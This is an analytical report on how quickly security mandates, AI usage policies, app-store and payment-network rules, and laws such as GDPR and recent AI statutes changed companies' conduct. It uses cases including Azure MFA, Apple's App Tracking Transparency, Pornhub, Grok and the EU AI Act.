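Microsoft first announced in May 2024 that it would require multifactor authentication (MFA) from people who manage Azure systems, and in August it warned administrators to turn MFA on by 15 October, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Microsoft now enforces MFA on Azure Portal sign-ins for all tenants*. Enforcement began in October on the websites that customers use to manage their accounts. By March 2025 it covered every customer organisation that signs in to the main site, the Azure portal, according to Microsoft's *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication*. Customers had five months' notice before enforcement began, and the rollout took another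 five months.

The second phase covered command-line tools and automated scripts, which are harder to change because a script can't enter a code sent to a phone. Microsoft had planned to start it in early 2025. *Azure MFA Phase 2 Enforcement Roll-Out* (Mike Smith, 2025) gives a later date of 1 September, and Microsoft finally settled on 1 October. Practical 365's *Practical Protection* remarks that Microsoft used to let its deadlines pass but has generally kept recent security deadlines.

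Microsoft gave customers no way to opt out, though those with complex systems could postpone the first phase until 30 September 2025 and the second until 1 July 2026. The latest deadline was 26 months after the first announcement. Microsoft hasn't said how many customers asked for more time. The rule excludes Azure's separate government clouds and applies to the people who manage a system, not to everyone who uses an app hosted on it.

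Google Cloud announced a similar rule in November 2024. It planned to start with reminders, require MFA for password logins in early 2025, and extend the rule by the end of that year to companies that run their own login systems. Google began enforcing the rule for personal accounts in May 2025 and set later dates for business accounts.

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code, has published better figures on adoption. In May 2022 it said it would require two-factor authentication for everyone who contributed code by the end of 2023. About 16.5% of its active users had it at the time. GitHub began with small groups in March 2023 and gave each person 45 days to enrol before restricting the account. In April 2024 it reported that 95% of the contributors it had told to enrol had done so.

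GitHub first chose the people whose code mattered most to other software, so the 95% describes only some of its users. It reported a 54% increase in adoption among all active contributors. If that increase is relative to the original 16.5%, only about a quarter of them used two-factor authentication by then.

| Rule | Announced | First enforced | Notice (months) | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
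| GitHub, code contributors | May 2022 | March 2023 | 10 | 95% of those told to enrol, by April 2024 |
| Azure, management websites | May 2024 | October 2024 | 5 | All customer organisations on the main site, by March 2025 |
| Google Cloud, personal accounts | November 2024 | May 2025 | 6 | No figure published |
| Azure, command-line tools | August 2024 | October 2025 | 14 | Postponements until July 2026 |

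Cyber insurers also took about a year to make MFA a near-universal condition of coverage, but they mostly just asked customers whether they had it. Azure checks for it at every login, so a company without the MFA it claimed to have, as Travelers alleged of International Control Services, couldn't have got into its own Azure controls. Customers can't easily pretend to follow a rule that a provider enforces in software, as long as the software can detect whether they follow it. Software can easily detect a missing login code, but not whether a doctor has read an AI-written note.

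### AI usage policies

AI developers have similar power over the companies that build on their models. Most deployers reach a model through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets one company's software send requests to another's. Each request carries a key that identifies the account. The developer can refuse a request, slow the account down or cancel the key. Cancelling the key immediately disables the AI features of every product that relies on it.

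The developer's usage policy sets out what customers may do. Anthropic's requires a qualified professional to review advice in areas such as healthcare, law and insurance before it reaches a consumer, and the business to disclose that it used AI. The insurer in the invented example imposed a similar condition on medical practices, but Anthropic didn't have to wait for a renewal cycle. However, the model's answer leaves Anthropic's servers before any professional sees it, so Anthropic can't tell whether anyone reviewed it.

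A deployer that rents a model from a cloud provider has to follow the rules of both the provider and the model's developer. Customers of AWS's Bedrock service, for instance, must accept the developer's licence as well as AWS's terms. AWS doesn't let model developers see customers' prompts, so Anthropic relies on Amazon to notice misuse of Claude on Bedrock. Microsoft scans requests to OpenAI models on Azure, but approved customers can turn off human review of flagged requests.

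Developers can rewrite these policies at any time, and large developers do so about once a year. OpenAI removed its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 without advance notice, and revised the policy again in January and October 2025. On 15 August 2025, Anthropic announced a revision that took effect on 15 September. Anthropic added detail on hacking and AI agents, and stated that the rule on professional review didn't apply to dealings between businesses. Three weeks after that announcement, it barred companies more than half owned by entities from countries such as China, with immediate effect. Some of these changes loosened the rules, which developers can do as quickly as they can tighten them.

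### How developers enforce them

Anthropic reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. It received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 of the bans. Most of the banned accounts probably belonged to individuals, or to people opening many accounts at once, so the total shows little about how often businesses have lost access. OpenAI counts organised operations rather than accounts. In the roughly 20 months to October 2025, it disrupted more than 40 networks, including covert propaganda campaigns and fraud rings.

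Enforcement can be quick once a developer knows what to look for. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and it believes the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. The group had already broken into a few of its targets.

Banned users often return under another name. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. Resellers spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic shut down. Anthropic's terms had already excluded these customers because it didn't offer Claude in China.

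Suspensions have more effect on a business with a reputation and a product to protect. In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model, had told testers where to find knives and had discussed sex. OpenAI suspended the toy's maker, FoloToy, within about a day. FoloToy took its toys off sale for a safety review and resumed selling the bear before the end of the month. As with Parler and Unit 8200, OpenAI's suspension came after outsiders had published what the customer was doing.

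Developers also use this power against competitors. In June 2025 Anthropic gave the coding tool Windsurf less than five days' notice before cutting most of its direct access to Claude. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf had to find other suppliers of Claude and steer users to Google's models.

A deployer that fears such a cut-off can use models from several developers, or download an open-weight model (one whose files the developer has published) and run its own copy, which the developer can't shut off. The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by months, so many products would lose some quality in the switch, but the business could continue.

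### The rule on identifying foreign customers

A provider can't keep a banned customer out if it doesn't know who its customers are. Since 2021, the US government has tried to make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. On 19 January that year, the day before he left office, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose within 180 days a rule requiring this, to stop hackers from renting American servers under false names.

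The department asked for comments in September 2021 and published a proposed rule only in January 2024, 30 months after the deadline. By then President Biden had asked the department to cover AI as well. Providers and their foreign resellers would have had to collect and check customers' names, addresses and means of payment. They would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyber attacks.

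Cloud companies objected to the cost, and to collecting so much information about customers who posed no threat. The comment period closed in April 2024. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That removed the basis for the reports on AI training but left his own 2021 order in place. Five years after the 2021 order, the department still hadn't issued a final rule.

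Banks already have to identify their customers, so the idea wasn't new, and two presidents from different parties had backed it. Almost all of the delay was time spent deciding. Even a finished rule wouldn't have required providers to suspend anyone, and its AI reports would have covered foreign customers, while most frontier developers are American.

### Why clouds rarely discipline frontier developers

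Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, and a developer that lost them could not quickly replace them. In theory a cloud provider could refuse to run a model until its developer had passed a safety test. No major provider is widely known to have suspended a frontier developer for unsafe conduct, and the financial ties between providers and developers largely explain why.

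| Developer | Ties to cloud providers by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft owned about 27% of it; OpenAI had promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services and $38 billion of AWS services |
| Anthropic | Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google owned about 14%; Microsoft had agreed to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic to buy $30 billion of Azure services |
| Google | Runs its own cloud |
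| Meta and xAI | Train models largely in their own data centres |

Amazon lost one customer of modest size when it suspended Parler, but Microsoft would risk much more by suspending OpenAI. At the end of 2025, Microsoft's customers had contracted for $625 billion of business that they had not yet received or paid for in full. OpenAI accounted for about 45% of that, or roughly $280 billion. A suspension would put this income at risk and reduce the value of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. It would also hurt other customers, because Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on Azure and uses them in its Copilot assistants.

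Owning part of a developer could also give a cloud provider a reason to prevent disasters, since a catastrophe would destroy the value of its stake. But the provider gains from the developer's fast growth until then, and bears only part of any harm to outsiders. Insisting on slower releases would also help developers that rent from rival providers or, in Microsoft's and Google's case, the provider's own competing models. A competition authority could see such an intervention as an attempt to hold back a rival.

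Cloud providers have influence over the AI developers they invest in. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The contracts gave the cloud companies rights such as a share of revenue, access to confidential information and, in some cases, a say in certain decisions. They also required the developers to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. These terms protect the investment, and they would need added clauses on testing or security before they could serve as a check on dangerous models.

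A cloud provider can more easily decline to sell a model than cut off the company that makes it. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, a day after its chatbot had praised Hitler on X. Microsoft, which already sold earlier Grok models, added Grok 4 to Azure's general catalogue only in late September, with Microsoft's own content filters. Business customers on Azure got a more cautious version, but xAI offered Grok 4 directly from its own servers throughout.

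The large developers have also made themselves harder to suspend by renting from several companies. By the end of 2025, customers could buy Claude from all three of the largest cloud providers, and OpenAI had added AWS, Oracle and others to Azure. Anthropic and OpenAI were also planning their own data centres. If one provider cut them off, they would lose capacity and probably months of work, because software tuned for Google's or Amazon's chips doesn't run well on Nvidia's without changes. They could still use other providers unless several acted together, and competitors that agree to refuse a customer risk breaking antitrust law.

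## App store and payment network rules

An AI developer can rent computing from several clouds at once, but in most countries an iPhone app can reach users only through Apple's App Store. Android users can install apps from outside Google's Play Store, though most don't. Visa and Mastercard handle most card payments outside China. When one of these four companies changes its rules, the change applies to a huge number of businesses, few of which are large enough to negotiate.

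### How a gatekeeper acts

Apple checks every new app and update against its published guidelines. It says it reviews 90% of submissions within a day. In 2024 it reviewed about 7.8 million submissions and rejected about 1.9 million. It can remove an app already on sale or expel its developer. Under Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025), developers are responsible for everything in their apps, including other companies' software, so they are responsible for a harmful answer even if someone else trained the model.

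A merchant connects to Visa or Mastercard through a contract with a bank, and the network can fine the bank for what the merchant sells. Banks that drop a merchant report it to a Mastercard database, where the entry lasts five years. A merchant that loses one bank may therefore struggle to find another.

A new app store guideline usually applies to an app when its developer next submits an update, which can be months later. Only about 7% of apps on Apple's and Google's stores received an update in an average month, in the sample studied in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026). If every app had the same chance of an update, about half would not have been updated after ten months. Popular apps are updated far more often, so a rule takes effect for most users before it takes effect for most apps. To enforce the rule on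 apps that haven't been updated, the store has to set a date on which it removes them or withdraws something they depend on.

Companies comply quickly when most of their revenue passes through one gate. They weigh the cost of complying against what they expect to lose if they don't:

expected loss = *p* × *s* × *R* × *T*

A company's expected loss from being removed by a gatekeeper is *p* × *s* × *R* × *T*, where *p* is the chance of removal, *s* is the share of the company's revenue that passes through the gatekeeper, *R* is its monthly revenue and *T* is the number of months it would be shut out. German officials found that up to 60% of app publishers' turnover depends on Apple's distribution, according to PPC Land's *Apple faces four-month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026). A company that earns $10 million a month, 60% of it through Apple, would lose $18 million if Apple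 removed its app for three months. If the company puts the chance of removal at 10%, its expected loss is $1.8 million, or $600,000 if only 20% of its revenue comes through Apple.

### App Tracking Transparency

Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a random code that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps. Until 2021, apps could read it unless the user had turned on a setting that blocked it. Since then, under App Tracking Transparency (ATT), an app can read it only if the user agrees in a standard prompt.

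Apple announced App Tracking Transparency (ATT) in June 2020 and planned to introduce it that September. It then postponed enforcement until 2021 to give developers more time to prepare (TechRadar, *Apple's huge iOS 14 privacy upgrade won't actually matter until next year*, 2020). The Associated Press's *Apple to crack down on tracking iPhone users in early spring* (2021) linked the delay to an outcry led by Facebook. ATT took effect on 26 April 2021, ten months after the announcement. The postponement accounted for about seven of those months, so a large partner's objections delayed the rule but didn't make Apple drop it.

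After that, ATT spread as fast as people updated their phones. *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023) cites research in which tracking on mobile devices fell by about 70%. The biggest drop came with the next version of Apple's software, in late May, probably because a red badge in the phone's settings prompted people to install it. App makers couldn't delay the change, because the phone itself withheld the identifier.

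Most iPhone users refused to let apps track them. Engadget's *Only 4 percent of US iPhone users have agreed to app tracking* cites figures from the analytics firm Flurry showing that 4% of American users and 12% of users worldwide opted in during the first 12 days. Adjust, another firm, reported rates of 16% in May 2021 and 25% in 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*. Adjust's figure had risen to 38% by early 2026.

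Some of the gap arises because the firms count differently. Flurry's refusals include people who turned off all tracking requests in their settings and may never have seen a prompt (Balasubramanian 2022, *App Tracking Transparency Opt-In Rate*). Flurry also counts a person once per app, so someone who refuses in ten apps counts as ten refusals.

### What ATT cost and who paid

Kraft and colleagues measured the effect on advertising directly. In the United States, the share of Apple ad traffic that advertisers could track fell from 73% to 18%. Advertisers paid 51% more to reach a user they could track. If an ad shown to an untrackable user sells for $1.00, the average price fell from about $1.37 to $1.09, roughly a fifth. Kraft and colleagues estimate that publishers lost 21% of their ad revenue from Apple users. One author runs an advertising technology company, but the one-fifth drop in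 price follows from the reported prices and shares.

In February 2022, Meta's finance chief forecast that Apple's changes would cost the company "on the order of $10 billion" that year (Carpenter, 2022), nearly 9% of the roughly $115 billion Meta had earned from advertising in 2021. Meta was campaigning against the rule at the time, and its revenue was growing again by 2023.

Some of the cost fell on companies that had no say in how apps tracked people. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that the online shops most dependent on Meta advertising lost 8% to 40% of their revenue relative to less dependent shops, depending on the estimation method. Smaller shops bore most of the losses.

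### Whether tracking stopped

*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) is the best before-and-after test of the apps themselves. It compared versions of 1,759 apps from the British App Store from before and after Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT). The researchers examined each version's code, ran it on an iPhone for 30 seconds without touching the screen, and recorded the data it sent. The tests worked for 1,685 of the apps.

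| Measure | Before ATT | After ATT |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that sent the advertising identifier | 26% | 0% |
| Average number of tracking libraries in an app | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Average number of tracking domains contacted at first start | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Apps that sent the iPhone's model | 60% | 75% |

The researchers had set the second phone to refuse all tracking, so the drop to zero shows that refusing works, not that apps stopped collecting the code from people who agree. The other rows show little change. Apps carried about as many tracking libraries as before. These are pieces of ready-made software that report on users to an advertising or analytics company.

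Companies can also identify a device by combining details such as its model, language and software version, which is called fingerprinting. Apple bans this, but Kollnig and colleagues found nine apps using a shared identifier generated on the servers of Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. They reported it to Apple in November 2021. The following February, some of the apps were still fetching the identifier, and others had encrypted the exchange, so the researchers could no longer read it.

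Many apps complied only on paper with Apple's privacy labels, which were introduced a few months before ATT. Developers fill in these labels themselves to declare what data an app collects. About 22% of the apps declared that they collected nothing, but 80% of those contained at least one tracking library, and 69% contacted a tracking company as soon as they started.

Developers adjusted their business a little. Cheyre and colleagues compared Apple's store with Google's over the 18 months around the change. New apps on Apple's store dropped sharply but recovered within weeks. The average app's use of advertising software fell by about 9%, which the researchers call trivial because apps vary so much in how many such tools they use. They also found that about 7% more apps left the store, which they also consider a small effect. Ariel (2021), in *The Other Impact of App Tracking Transparency*,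 puts more weight on departures and argues that Apple removed apps that wouldn't ask for permission.

Economist Reinhold Kesler followed more than 580,000 Apple apps for four years and found almost no shift from advertising to charging users, according to PPC Land's *Apple ATT shifted 0.07% of apps to paid downloads* (2026). Among apps that survived until 2025, the share declaring that they collected data tied to an identified user rose from 10% to 24%. Part of that rise must come from developers filling in labels they had left blank. But newer apps also declared such data more often than older ones, especially names and email addresses, which can replace the missing advertising identifier.

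Apple's App Tracking Transparency changed one tracking practice completely and quickly, but many companies moved to others that Apple's software couldn't block. Still, European rules already required consent for most of this tracking, and Kollnig and colleagues found it worrying that one company's changes seemed to have achieved more than years of work by regulators.

Regulators have been slow to check Apple's power, too. Germany's competition authority began investigating Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT) prompt in June 2022 because Apple used a friendlier prompt for its own advertising. In August 2026, 50 months later, Apple agreed to remove the word "tracking" and a warning symbol from the ATT prompt and was given four months to do it. Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* reported that the changes will apply in almost all EU countries, and that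 France and Italy had already fined Apple a total of nearly €250 million.

### Tumblr, Parler and Pornhub

Gatekeepers act much faster against a single company. Apple removed Tumblr, a blogging site that allowed pornography, from the App Store on 16 November 2018, after an audit found child sexual abuse images that Tumblr's filters had missed. On 3 December Tumblr announced a ban on all adult content, which took effect on 17 December. Visits to the site fell from 521 million in December to 370 million in February.

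A former Tumblr engineer told Vox that the company had been working on a ban for about six months and that Apple's removal of the app sped it up. Tumblr's owner, Verizon, wanted to sell advertising, and advertisers disliked appearing next to pornography.

On 8 January 2021, two days after the Capitol riot, Apple gave Parler 24 hours to submit a plan for moderating its posts. Google suspended the app that day, and Apple removed it on 9 January, shortly before Parler lost its hosting. Apple rejected one attempt to return, then let the app back on 17 May after Parler added stronger filters. The iPhone app hid posts that the filters labelled as hate, but people could still read them on Parler's website. Google didn't restore the app until September 2022.

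The card networks got the fastest result. On 4 December 2020, Nicholas Kristof described videos of child abuse and rape on Pornhub in a *New York Times* column. Visa and Mastercard began investigating. Pornhub stopped accepting uploads from unverified users on 8 December, but the networks still stopped processing its payments on 10 December. By 14 December, Pornhub had suspended every video from an unverified uploader pending checks, which reduced its library from more than 13 million videos to fewer than 5 million.

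| Case | What the gatekeeper did | What changed | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | Card networks stopped payments, 10 December 2020 | Unverified videos taken down, 14 December 2020 | 4 |
| Tumblr | Apple removed the app, 16 November 2018 | Ban on adult content began, 17 December 2018 | 31 |
| Parler | Apple removed the app, 9 January 2021 | Filtered iPhone app returned, 17 May 2021 | 128 |
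| ATT | Apple announced the rule, 22 June 2020 | Phones began withholding the identifier, 26 April 2021 | 308 |

These times start when the gatekeeper acted, so they leave out how long it had tolerated the problem. PayPal had dropped Pornhub more than a year before Visa and Mastercard did. The three companies that had to comply could do so by hiding or deleting material they already held, which takes far less time than redesigning a product.

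### Store rules for AI apps

Google announced its first separate rule on generative AI in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, and gave developers until early 2024 to comply, 9to5Google (2023) reported. The rule requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive material without leaving the app. Google's *AI-Generated Content* also requires developers to prevent banned output, such as content that exploits children, and tells them to use the reports to moderate their apps. The policy covers image generators, and chatbots if conversation is a central feature of the app.

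A reviewer can see in seconds whether an app has a report button, but it is much harder to tell whether anybody reads the reports, so developers can easily comply only on paper. Google's ban on harmful output is more demanding, but no reviewer can test more than a tiny fraction of the requests that users will make. In June 2024, Google published further guidance because developers had asked what it expected of them (Google 2024).

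Apple's main AI rule requires apps to disclose when they share personal data with "third-party AI" and to get the user's explicit permission first. *Apple updates App Store rules on data use* (Sifaoui, 2025) dates the rule to mid-November 2025. Apple's guidelines already required permission for sharing personal data, so the new wording mostly stops developers from claiming that sharing it with AI is exempt. iGeeksBlog's *Apple's New App Review Guidelines Tighten Rules on Apps Sharing Personal Data* pointed out that Apple hadn't said which kinds of AI it meant or how strictly it would enforce the rule.

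Apple enforces this rule at least some of the time. In *iOS App Review*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one developer complains that Apple repeatedly rejected an app because it didn't explain what data it sent to an AI service, name the recipient and ask permission. The rule has the same weakness that Kollnig and colleagues found with fingerprinting. An iPhone can withhold an advertising identifier, but it can't detect whether an app maker's server passes a user's text on to an AI developer. Google added a similar requirement for Android in July 2026, according to *Apple App Store AI Data Sharing Guidelines*, a post by the software-testing company QAwerk.

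### "Nudify" apps

Apple's and Google's app stores already banned apps that use AI to undress people in photographs. On 27 January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported 55 such apps on Google Play and 47 in the App Store, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). Apple said it had removed 28 of them within about a week of hearing from the group and CNBC, according to Apple World Today's *Apple and Google's app stores continue to host dozens of 'nudify' apps* (2026). Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI 'nudify' apps* (2026) reported that Apple had removed 24 and Google had suspended several.

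Eleven weeks later, Campaign for Accountability's second *TTP Report* (2026) found that the stores were still approving nudify apps and sometimes led users to them through search suggestions and advertisements. IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reports that the stores had rated 31 of the apps as suitable for minors, and that Apple removed 15 and Google seven after journalists asked about them.

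The stores removed apps within days of somebody pointing them out. But they had approved these apps even though their rules already prohibited them, and outsiders had to find them twice. An honest description, such as "photo editor", can fail to reveal what an app will do with the right request. The stores also take up to 30% of what users spend in the apps, as Android Authority noted, which gives them little financial reason to look harder. In May a coalition of 55 groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against both companies, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that joined the request.

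### Grok in January 2026

Around the turn of the year, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of real women and children into sexualized images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. According to Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until X's owner, Elon Musk, dealt with the problem. iDrop News' *Is Apple's 'Safe' App Store a Myth?* reported that the senators argued "turning a blind eye" would undermine Apple's claim that its control of the App Store keeps users safe.

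Neither store removed either app. Apple took no public action, but in April NBC News obtained a letter in which Apple told the senators it had privately threatened to remove Grok. MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026) quotes the letter's main passages. Apple reviewed new versions of both apps and decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not, so it rejected the Grok update and warned that it could remove the app. Apple approved a later version, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

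Apple got xAI, a frontier developer, to change a product within weeks, but it is unclear how much its threat to pull Grok from the App Store contributed. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in the same month, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. X had limited image generation to paying users by 9 January, and on 14 January it added limits on editing pictures of real people. Users could easily get around some of the changes, according to MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026).

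Apple had treated Tumblr more harshly, removing the app before Tumblr had changed anything. iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* gives Apple some credit for working behind the scenes but faults it for not acting sooner. A proud owner may well respond faster to a private threat than to a public one. But other developers can't learn from a threat they never hear about, and until April nobody outside the companies could judge whether Apple had enforced its rules at all.

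### AI outside the stores

Removal from the App Store would have hurt Grok less than it hurt Tumblr, since people could still have used Grok on its own website and through X in a browser. Other frontier developers also depend less on the stores than most app makers do. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that people spent about $2.5 billion in ChatGPT's mobile app in 2025, roughly a fifth of OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, many of which use its models through an API, which app stores don't review.

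App stores also seem unlikely to remove a leading AI app. Apple needs these companies, because Siri can pass questions to ChatGPT and Apple planned to base part of a new version on Google's Gemini, according to Digital Watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data*. Google runs a store in which its own chatbot competes. In August 2025 xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging that the App Store favoured ChatGPT, so removing Grok five months later would have given xAI a new argument. Apple was willing to cost Meta billions with ATT, but that rule applied to every app, whereas removing a leading AI app would single out one large company.

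App store rules also apply only to the app. A store can demand a filter, an age rating or a consent screen, and the developer can add one without changing the underlying model. xAI, for example, could satisfy Apple by blocking certain requests in Grok. Neither store's rules cover how a developer trained a model, what dangerous abilities it tested for or how well it guards the model's files. These questions matter most for frontier developers, and an app reviewer can't answer them by testing the app on a phone.

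Payment companies can also affect which AI models a website hosts. Civitai is a website where people share AI image models, including small add-on files that make an image generator depict a particular person. In April 2025 it tightened its rules to try to keep its card processor. The processor still stopped serving it on 23 May because it allowed explicit AI images. That day Civitai banned models and images of real people, citing new laws as well as pressure from payment companies. 404 Media reported that by July users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

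## Legislation: from proposal to changed conduct

Civitai banned AI images of real people in May 2025, citing laws that included the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed four days earlier. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint, but gave them until May 2026 to set up a removal process. Civitai acted a year before that duty applied, partly because of pressure from payment companies.

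### The stages of a statute

A statute goes through five stages: proposal, passage, a delay before it takes effect, official guidance on what it requires, and first enforcement. Decision time ends at passage, when the notice period begins. Companies need the guidance early in that period to plan around it, but regulators often finish it only weeks before the deadline.

Some companies change their conduct before a legislature votes. On 28 October 2025 two US senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The next day Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November. In September 2025 OpenAI had announced new protections for teenagers on the day of a Senate hearing about chatbots and children. Parents whose children had died by suicide were suing both companies at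 the time, so the prospect of legislation is only one possible cause.

A company that moves early may hope to make a law unnecessary, or at least milder. It may also need more time to rebuild a product than the notice period allows. But if the bill dies or the deadline slips, the company has spent money that its rivals kept. Suppose early preparation costs *c*, and leaving it late would add *r* in rushed work and lost sales. If *q* is the chance that the duty takes effect on schedule, waiting costs *q*(*c* + *r*) on average, so early preparation is cheaper only when

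*q* > *c* / (*c* + *r*)

With *c* at $10 million and *r* at $5 million, a company should prepare early only if it estimates that *q* is above two-thirds. When a legislature postpones one deadline, companies have a reason to lower their estimate of *q* for the next.

### GDPR: six years to a deadline

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) controls how organisations handle personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. It is the best-studied technology law of recent decades.

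| Stage | Date | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's proposal | January 2012 | 0 |
| Adoption | April 2016 | 51 |
| Regulators' final guidelines on consent | April 2018 | 75 |
| Application | May 2018 | 76 |
| First large fine (€50 million, for Google in France) | January 2019 | 84 |

Deciding on the law took two-thirds of the 76 months, partly because members of the European Parliament proposed almost 4,000 amendments. Companies then had two years' notice, and many left the work until the end. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) dates the rise of consent management platforms, the software behind most cookie pop-ups, to early 2018. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) followed 11,819 websites in GDPR countries for nine years and found that, of the 76 platforms that eventually reached more than ten sites,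 fewer than 20 were in use before the law applied.

Some companies used the notice period to limit how much of their business GDPR covered. In April 2018 Facebook prepared to move about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish subsidiary's terms to its American parent's, so that GDPR would no longer cover them. The *Los Angeles Times* and *Chicago Tribune* blocked European readers when the law took effect.

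GDPR also prompted useful work inside companies. According to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), they had to audit the data they collected and closely examine their suppliers. The paper adds that many of their consent requests probably broke the law.

### What websites and apps did

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracks which outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics companies, more than 27,000 leading websites used for visitors from the EU. The records begin before GDPR took effect and continue through the end of 2018. One week after it took effect, the websites used 15% fewer vendors, but by the end of the year the total had returned to its earlier level.

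The cut in vendors therefore lasted about seven months at most, after a process of more than six years. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) notes in its review of this research that concentration among vendors rose by 17%, mainly benefiting companies such as Facebook and Google. This increase had also faded by the end of 2018.

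Websites' use stayed lower only for advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. A likely explanation is that websites cut back because they expected enforcement, and once the first months passed without heavy fines, they restored whatever nobody was policing.

*The Unwanted Sharing Economy* (2018), which used a smaller set of measurements, also found an initial drop in the number of outside companies embedded in websites around the start of GDPR. Only a study of later years could show whether those companies returned.

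Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the arrival of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimate that the loss of new apps, some of which would have become popular, would reduce both total app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

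The timing supports a large effect, but its size is less certain. Almost every app on the store had European users, so Janssen and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison. Google also sometimes removes neglected apps for unrelated reasons. Many of the apps that left had few users, and the estimate of consumers' losses doesn't include the value of privacy. Even so, a fall of a third is far larger than the 7% rise in departures that Cheyre and colleagues linked to Apple's tracking prompt.

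GDPR reduced the number of apps, but the typical app that remained did not track people less. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) compared nearly two million Android apps from the British store and found that the average app included trackers from about as many companies after the law as before. The share of apps with more than ten trackers was still 15%.

Consent pop-ups became a clear example of compliance only on paper. In late 2019, researchers found that a single request for consent on the five largest consent platforms covered a median of 315 vendors, according to *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding*. On the most popular platform, a request nearly always covered 542. Visitors can't realistically read 542 privacy policies, so clicking "accept" shows very little about what they want.

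Enforcement against the largest companies was much slower than the deadline suggested. On 25 May 2018, the day GDPR began to apply, the Austrian campaign group noyb complained that Facebook and Instagram were forcing users to accept personalised advertising. Ireland's regulator announced fines of €390 million in January 2023, 55 months later. In November 2023, Meta began offering European users a choice between consenting and paying for an ad-free version. The change came almost 12 years after GDPR was proposed.

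A statute already in force can change a new product much faster. Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR to block ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, four months after its release. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April with an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

### How fast AI laws have moved

AI laws have taken anything from four months to more than six years to go from proposal to binding duties.

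| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Date set for duties | Months from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| Take It Down Act, removal duty | June 2024 | May 2025 | May 2026 | 23 |
| Colorado's AI Act | April 2024 | May 2024 | June 2026, postponed from February | 27 |
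| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | Mid-2024 | August 2025 | 51 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | Mid-2024 | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | 79 |
| California's SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed, September 2024 | None | None |

China was fastest because its measures were agency rules issued under existing data and security laws, not a new statute. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, led the agencies and published a draft on 11 April 2023. The final version took effect on 15 August. A fairer comparison would be with an American agency's rule, such as the GSA clause on AI, which took seven and a half months.

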